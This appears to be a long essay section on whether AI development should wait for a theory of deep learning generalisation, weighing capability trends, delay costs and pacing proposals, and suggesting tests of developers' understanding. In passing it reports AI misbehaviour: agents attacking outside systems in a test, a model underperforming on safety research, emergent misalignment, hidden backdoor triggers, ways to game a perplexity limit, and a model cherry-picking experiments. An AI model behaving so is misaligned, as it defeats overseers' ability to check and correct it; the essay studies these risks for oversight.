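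However, Cugnot's accident is weak evidence for putting theory first. He would not have learned from a complete theory of heat that his vehicle needed brakes, but he might have learned it from a slow test in an open field. Fermi's reactor is a better example for people who want a theory before the first dangerous attempt. His team could learn from small piles that were incapable of a runaway reaction, because the same number, k, described both the small piles and the large one. AI developers can similarly predict a large model's loss from small models, but they have no equivalent of k for predicting whether it will behave safely.

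## The case for continuing without a theory

People can oppose waiting and still accept that networks can behave unpredictably. Some argue that progress has never depended on theory, or that theorists need larger models to study. Others argue that better theory would speed up AI development, or that AI systems will produce the theory themselves.

### Capability has grown without theory

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on 9 November 2026, up from the previous high of 169, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without this training improved by 6 points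 a year. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024. From there, a rise of 14 points a year would have reached about 167 by Fable 5.2's release, and a rise of 6 points a year about 150.

Larger training runs explain less of this rise than many outsiders assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress.

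Algorithmic progress need not come from theory, because the term covers any improvement that lets developers do more with the same computing power. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives filtering the training data as an example. A better filter that halves the computing power needed to reach some level of capability counts as a twofold gain, even if nobody can explain why it works.

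Some of the gains don't appear in pretraining loss, the quantity that developers forecast best. This is a language model's loss on ordinary text before the later stages of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan's data show nearly identical pretraining losses for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. The three models scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored lower on the index, at 137 to o3's 149. Reinforcement learning after pretraining can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

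The evaluation group METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025. Progress on measures of capability has not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about what this means.

They also disagree about why capability has grown faster at some companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running comment thread, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of improvement on Epoch's index roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help write its code. Nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale training in reasoning gave both companies the same boost, and that Anthropic got it later.

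Developers have made AI far more capable without an accepted theory of why it generalises, and they can't fully explain their own recent progress. This refutes the strong form of the capability claim, that such a theory must come before more capable AI. Trial and error could still stop producing gains one day, but Fable 5.2 scored above the existing trend, so there is no sign of that yet. The mild form of the claim still holds, because theory has helped with some details, such as choosing learning rates for large models.

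None of this counts against the reliability claim. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of its employees. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capability is also getting harder to measure. If anything, rapid growth in capability makes the reliability claim more pressing, because people give more important work to more capable systems.

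### Do theorists need larger models to study?

Theorists can't explain a regularity that nobody has seen, and some regularities appear only in large models. For example, Simon and colleagues note that as language models improve, their internal representations become more like those of models trained on images, and the resemblance is greater for larger models. Researchers noticed this only after several years of scaling. The success of large models has also drawn physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists into the field.

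Small models can also mislead. Before 2017, the usual network for text was the LSTM, which reads one word after another. Hans Gundlach and others estimated how much computing power the transformer saves by comparison. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives their figures:

| Computing power used for training | Transformer's advantage over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ operations | about 6 times |
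| 10¹⁷ operations | about 28 times |
| The level at which researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 | about 91 times (extrapolated) |

Between the first two rows, the advantage slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in computing power. A theorist who had only the smallest models would have seen that the transformer was better, but not that it would change the field. Other innovations would have looked useless. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many of them help little, or even do harm, in small training runs and become valuable only in large ones.

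The same is true of some failures. A theory of generalisation tested only on GPT-4o mini, for example, could have missed emergent misalignment altogether.

This is a good argument for giving theorists access to large models, but those models already exist. Researchers can download open models with many billions of parameters and record everything that happens inside them. They still can't explain some regularities in much smaller networks. One of these, the neural feature ansatz, concerns the weights of a network's first layer, W₁. After training, they approximately satisfy

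W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ E[∇ₓf ∇ₓfᵀ]

where ∇ₓf measures how much the output changes with each input. In other words, the first layer comes to emphasise the combinations of inputs that most affect the answer. The rule often predicts the most important of these combinations accurately, but Simon and colleagues report that theorists have only partly explained it.

A larger model would add to this backlog and might not help anyone clear it. The argument also has no end point, because the next larger model might always show something new. The argument would justify building a larger model only if theorists could name a question that present models can't answer.

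A weaker version of the argument is harder to dismiss, because a theory that fits every existing model might fail for one that used a thousand times as much computing power. Similarly, estimates of the transformer's advantage from the smallest runs would have been far too low. Someone would eventually have to build the larger model to find out. But theorists could publish their predictions for it first, so this is a reason to alternate between developing theory and building larger models, rather than to build them without a theory.

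### Theory can speed up capability

If better theory helps developers build more capable systems, funding it could shorten the time left to make those systems safe. The tuning method μP is the clearest example so far, and better rules for dividing a computing budget and better training methods have similar effects.

According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, developers generally chose good settings for transformers, with one large exception. Until 2022, they followed a scaling rule that led them to build models, such as DeepMind's Gopher, too large for the amount of training data. By DeepMind's corrected formula, a model with about 16 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens would reach Gopher's loss with about a quarter of the training compute.

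A newer example is Muon, a method for updating a network's parameters that can replace AdamW. Simon and colleagues count it among the training methods that theory inspired. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, estimates that Muon gives about a twofold gain, roughly the same as the earlier switch from plain gradient descent to AdamW.

Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide doubles about every nine months. For a developer whose computing budget grows at that rate, a twofold saving is equivalent to nine months of growth, and a fourfold saving to eighteen. However, DeepMind's corrected rule is empirical, so not all of the saving comes from theory.

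Safety researchers have worried for years that their work could help others build more capable AI. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute decided, partly for this reason, to keep most of its new research private by default. Interpretability research has since provided an example. The designers of H3, a 2022 alternative to the transformer, tested their ideas on tasks modelled on induction circuits, which interpretability researchers at Anthropic had discovered.

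In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan considered whether researchers should publish such discoveries. They concluded that the answer depends on how much each result helps alignment and how easily others could use it to increase capability. They suggested showing the riskier results to a small, trusted group first.

AI companies also treat knowledge as something that can speed up their rivals. When METR examined how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about risk. It did so to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This evidence was not a theory of generalisation, but the case shows that the information outsiders need to judge a danger may also help competitors move faster.

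Defenders of theory can answer that it does more for safety than for capability. Simon and colleagues hope it will help with both, by reducing the need for tuning, providing a rigorous basis for safety work and helping regulators describe the systems they regulate. They do not estimate whether safety or capability would benefit more.

There is good reason to expect theory to help safety more than capability. Trial and error works well for capability, because developers can see at once whether a change has lowered the loss or raised a score. Without μP, developers could still have tuned large models, at greater expense. Trial and error works much less well for behaviour in conditions that nobody can test, so theory can add more there. It is also hard to argue both that capability doesn't need theory and that theory would greatly speed it up, though theory can save money without being necessary.

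The kind of theory matters too, because some theories mostly help capability, such as a formula for the best learning rate. A method for predicting whether a network trained to recognise cows will learn to detect the cows or the grass around them mostly helps reliability, although a company could also use it to choose training data for a more capable model. Funders who worry about acceleration could therefore support work on which rule a network learns and leave training efficiency to the companies, which have a strong incentive to pay for it.

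This argument only weakly supports continuing without a theory. Theory could be dangerous if developers put every new insight straight into larger models, but if they had agreed to wait, the same insights would do much less to shorten the time available.

### Could AI produce the theory?

AI systems have recently solved mathematical problems that had defeated people for decades. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and translated the proof into Lean, a proof-checking language, the next day. OpenAI published both versions with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a long-standing question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence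 solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) reports that proof checkers accepted a formal version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

AI has also proved theorems about training methods. In August 2025 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave GPT-5 Pro a paper on when each step of gradient descent is guaranteed to lower the loss by no more than the step before. If the loss surface is a single valley whose curvature never exceeds β, the paper showed that this holds for step sizes up to 1/β and can fail above 1.75/β. GPT-5 Pro proved it for step sizes up to 1.5/β, but by then the human researchers had already closed the gap by proving it up to 1.75/β. Two months later, Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at the University of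 California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT to help prove that a well-known faster version of gradient descent always settles on one solution.

Both results also assume convexity, which means that the loss surface has no separate valleys. A neural network's loss surface is not convex. A computer can check that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but someone has to train networks and compare them with the theory to find out whether those assumptions describe a real network.

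Deep learning theory already has many correct theorems whose assumptions fit real networks badly, such as those about the neural tangent kernel. An AI system could prove many more theorems about infinitely wide networks without helping anyone predict how a cow classifier will respond to a photograph of a beach. Nobody has yet stated the problem of why deep learning generalises as precisely as mathematicians have stated local smoothing or the invariant subspace problem, so much of the work would be finding such a statement.

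AI systems may be able to do that work too. They can write code, train small networks and analyse the results, and deep learning is unusually easy to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models. If that share keeps growing, AI could soon propose assumptions and run the experiments to test them.

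But the same systems would also speed up capability research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects that progress may accelerate as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much larger, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Capability research may benefit first, because an AI system can easily check whether an idea raises a benchmark score but has no comparable score for whether a theory will hold in conditions that nobody can test.

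Simon and colleagues give three reasons for people to keep working on theory even if AI might overtake them. First, theory is already useful and will become more so. Second, they think AI is unlikely to solve deep learning theory suddenly and on its own, and they expect breakthroughs to come from experts working with AI. Third, safety will require some human oversight, and people need a theory they can understand to provide it.

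After the autumn of 2026, the second reason looks weaker for proofs, but it still holds for the choice of assumptions. The third reason is the strongest, because it would apply even if AI did all the research. People could use a theory they didn't understand to set learning rates, since they would soon see whether the settings worked. They would have much less reason to trust it to predict what an AI would do with its first real chance to seize power.

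The main worry, which Yudkowsky and Soares share, is that people would be relying on systems they don't understand to explain those same systems. At least one OpenAI model has already done worse work on safety research.

Proof checkers remove part of this worry. A proof that passes the checker is valid even if an untrustworthy model wrote it, as long as people read the statement being proved carefully enough to know what it means. Experiments have no equivalent check, so a model could choose the networks on which its theory happens to work, or leave out the runs that went badly. People could guard against this by testing the theory's predictions on networks they choose themselves, but they couldn't test predictions about situations too dangerous to create.

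Even if AI is the best hope for a theory, whether capability should keep growing remains an open question. Current models can already prove hard theorems, and developers could use them to study generalisation before training stronger ones. A more capable model might find a theory sooner, but people would also have more reason to fear its mistakes.

### What delay would cost

People who oppose waiting often say that more people would die as a result, because advanced AI could cure diseases and make people much richer. Few of them estimate how much harm a delay would do. Barnett and colleagues, for example, give no estimate.

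The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to estimate it in years of life. In a 2026 paper, he supposes that the average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence cut the risk of death at every age to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let p be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Building it then increases average life expectancy if

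(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any p below about 97%.

The formula compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but those who want to wait for a theory mostly propose building it later. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and on Bostrom's assumptions each of those people loses the chance of a very long life. If the risk today were 20%, a year's delay would be worthwhile on this measure if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Simon and colleagues expect theorists to solve many of their open problems within about a decade, and a ten-year wait would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk from 20% to below about 14%.

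In his paper, Bostrom also considers delays during which the risk falls. He often favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full use, but warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

All these figures count only people alive today. In 2003 Bostrom also counted future generations, and concluded that lowering extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Which estimate someone prefers therefore depends largely on how much weight they give to people who don't exist yet.

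Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has estimated the trade-off in terms of income. In one of his examples, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. At the start, a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in a year. As people get richer, they value a year of life more highly relative to their consumption. It pays to keep using AI until

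yearly risk × value of a year of life = growth rate

so people should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If each doubling of income always adds the same amount to a person's well-being, that takes 40 years, by which time the total risk of extinction has reached 33%. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster, people should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

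A small change in one assumption about income therefore shortens the answer almost ninefold. The assumptions about AI are even less certain. Nobody knows the present risk, how many lives advanced AI would save or how soon. The case for waiting depends on how much a year of theoretical research would lower the risk, and nobody has measured that. The reduction might be close to zero if the year produced only more theorems about infinitely wide networks. But if it produced a dependable way to predict which rule a network will learn, the delay could be worthwhile even by Bostrom's calculation for people alive today.

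## What waiting for understanding would require

A delay lowers the risk only if researchers learn something useful during it. Anyone who proposes to wait therefore has to say which work would stop, what researchers would have to learn before it restarted, and who would decide that they had learned it. Most current proposals are clearer about what would stop than about what would end the wait.

### Halts that last until the science is ready

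The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The Statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that the work will be safe and under control, and until the public strongly supports it. More than 70,000 people have signed the Statement.

The Statement doesn't require a theory of generalisation. A complete explanation of a trained network, or a long record of tests, might persuade scientists just as well. But the Statement doesn't specify who would judge whether a consensus exists, and even well-informed experts such as Boaz Barak and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about how much gradual testing can show. It is also unclear where the ban would begin. Developers can forecast a new model's loss but not its abilities, so they may not know before a training run whether it would produce superintelligence.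 A regulator would have to stop development at some point short of superintelligence, and would need another measure to choose that point.

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares propose halting work on more capable AI through a treaty that would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also ban publishing research into more efficient AI methods. That would probably include work like μP, so the halt would stop some of the theory that other people are waiting for. They consider deep learning a dead end for alignment, so a theory of it would not be enough for them to end the halt. One alternative they suggest is enhancing human intelligence until people can solve the problem.

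### Slowing down instead of stopping

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that research into understanding models should catch up with capability while capability kept growing. "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," he wrote. He set a goal for 2027 of interpretability tools that could reliably detect most problems in a model. His plan does not stop development if the research falls behind. Twenty months later, Anthropic's interpretability team still did not trust its tools as the main line of defence.

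By then Amodei had changed his position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called on companies to slow the growth of capability, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems during a test. He wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This partly answers the objection that theorists need larger models to study, since Amodei once shared it and now thinks current models are good enough.

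Researchers could spend a year or two without learning what they need, though. Amodei wants outside evaluators, working inside each company, to confirm that developers have taken "adequate time" to make their models safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that the company making the proposal is currently winning the race.

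American legislators have proposed giving the decision to the government. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November 2026 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The Act includes emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Such powers help only once somebody has recognised the danger. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which could apply before anyone had found a specific fault (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Most of its measures would start after 18 months. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the best models would gain another 21 points in that time.

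### Company policies tied to safeguards

Several companies already have policies that link their next steps to tests and safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. The 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, publicly committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic tested each model for dangerous abilities and had to strengthen safeguards if a model crossed a threshold, but the policy did not require anyone to explain why the model generalised as it did.

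Even these thresholds became hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy the same month, and now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for its safety work, and Risk Reports, which estimate the danger from its models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps both.

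In April, Anthropic announced that it had met two of the roadmap's goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. A research project can be launched and still find nothing, so meeting the first goal is little evidence of how well anyone understands the models. Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects under way. It also clarified that it can still decide to pause development when the policy doesn't require it. GovAI prefers honesty about such constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

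### A limit on loss and a milestone for understanding

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has made the proposal that comes closest to waiting for knowledge. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he suggests that developers agree on a limit based partly on log-perplexity, the average pretraining loss per token. They would not cross that limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

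Pachocki expects major new abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The limit would therefore have to be based on a guess about where the danger begins.

The time it takes to reach a fixed limit also depends on the rate of progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures in which the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. OpenAI would take 11 months to get from 0.70 to 0.68 at the earlier rate and seven weeks at the later one. If theorists need several years to reach the milestone, the faster rate means that developers would give up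 far more progress by waiting.

Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 70, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 140. Their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50, so a limit of 0.68 would stop only the second. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) warns that this would happen in practice, because Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. A regulator could correct for this by measuring loss per word on a shared set of texts.

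Cheating would be harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any text that contains one, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick at once but might miss a subtler one.

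Kaplan welcomed the proposal in December 2026 but objected that it would miss the gains from reinforcement learning, which barely affect pretraining loss. A limit on pretraining alone would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). He recommends also tracking a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Tracking these would make a better limit, but they are mainly measures of capability, and the milestone requires a measure of what people know about the model.

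Ending the wait could also cause a dangerous jump in capability. Larsen and colleagues point out that companies would keep finding more efficient training methods while the limit was in force, and could use them all at once when it ended. The next model might then be far more capable than any of the models below the limit that researchers had studied to reach the milestone. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, but would prefer that it also restrict the build-up of unused methods.

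### When would a theory be finished?

"Wait for a theory of generalisation" is an even vaguer instruction than "wait for a better monitor". By Wilson's standard, such a theory already exists. Simon and colleagues expect answers to their open problems within about a decade, but many of those answers would not show which rule a particular network had learned. When Zhang's group showed in 2016 that the classical bounds were vacuous, a cautious regulator might have asked for a non-vacuous bound for a large model. Researchers produced one for language models in 2023, but only for a compressed model that performed too poorly to be useful.

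Whoever judged whether the theory was finished would also be under pressure. A company ready to train an expensive model would have good reason to say it was, while an opponent of advanced AI could always name another open problem. A better condition would specify what people must be able to do with their understanding, whatever theory or method they use.

### Tests that a developer could fail

One possible test of understanding is whether a developer can predict the side effects of a fine-tuning run before it happens. An outside examiner chooses the training data and a list of behaviours to measure. The developer may study the original model and the data, but may not fine-tune that model on the data. For each behaviour, the developer submits an upper limit that the true rate should exceed no more than 5% of the time. The examiner then fine-tunes the model and measures the rates.

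The developer could always be right by setting every limit at 100%, but those limits would be as vacuous as the classical error bounds. So a limit should count only if it is no higher than the rate the company can tolerate, say 1%, or no more than three times the measured rate. The table applies these rules to invented forecasts of published results on emergent misalignment.

| Training data and test questions | Forecast limit | Measured rate of misaligned answers | Result |
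|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, open questions (GPT-4o) | 1% | 20% | Fail, too low |
| Insecure code, open questions (GPT-4o) | 100% | 20% | Fail, vacuous |
| Insecure code, open questions (GPT-4o) | 30% | 20% | Pass |
| Insecure code for teaching, ordinary questions (GPT-4.1) | 1% | Near zero | Pass |
| Insecure code for teaching, with a note about a class (GPT-4.1) | 1% | 7.1% | Fail, too low |

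The developer whose forecast was 30% passes the test even though the model turned out badly, because the test measures foresight. That developer would have known not to train the model. The last two rows show why the examiner should choose the questions, since a developer who chose only ordinary ones would have missed the failure. A real test would need new data sets, because developers have read about these.

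A single success could be luck, so the examiner might require 100 forecasts and allow up to nine failures. A developer whose limits really fail 5% of the time would then have a 97% chance of passing, while one whose limits fail 20% of the time would have about a 0.2% chance. The forecasts must come from separate runs on varied data, because a hundred forecasts about one run could all fail for the same reason.

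Researchers cannot yet forecast the side effects of fine-tuning well. The best method Hunter and colleagues tried was to run the same fine-tuning on other models, and even that did not forecast the rates of the side effects. Assuming that one model will behave like another can also fail badly, as it would have for anyone who first fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the insecure code.

Another test would require developers to control what a model learns. The examiner names one of two rules that fit the training data equally well, and the developer has to choose extra examples, consistent with both, so that at least 95 of 100 retrained copies learn the named rule. Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment would have passed for the counting rule, which all 100 copies learned, but failed for the nesting rule, because those models averaged 49.7% on the strings that distinguish the two rules.

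To test whether developers can find a rule they did not choose, an examiner could hide one in a model. Betley and colleagues' Hitler persona, which appeared only when a question had a certain format, would suit this test. The developer would pass by identifying the trigger before a deadline, without access to the training data. Some test models should have no trigger, so that a developer can't pass by reporting one every time.

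All these tests would use existing models, but the decision to resume is about training a more capable one. Developers could submit forecasts for a slightly larger model, train it in isolation, and move on to the next size only if the forecasts were accurate. The wait would then be split into many short pauses, each ending with a result that either side could check. The developers would still need a reason to expect their methods to work in situations too dangerous to stage, such as an AI's first real chance to seize power.

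### Learning while rivals continue

A company that waits alone has only until its competitors build the dangerous system, because what it learns after that will be of little use. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common limits, but notes that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed an open letter asking for an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, which the AI Futures Project discusses in *How to pace the US frontier*.

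Companies would also have to use the delay to research why deep learning generalises. A developer could stop training larger models and spend the whole delay making its present ones cheaper to run. Anthropic proposes to publish, among other measures, how companies divide their computing power, which could show outsiders whether companies were spending the time on this research.

Evaluators inside the companies could record each forecast before the training run and measure the results afterwards. They could publish the limits and the measured rates without revealing how their company trains its models. Rivals would learn how well the company can predict its models' behaviour, but very little that would help them build a more capable model.
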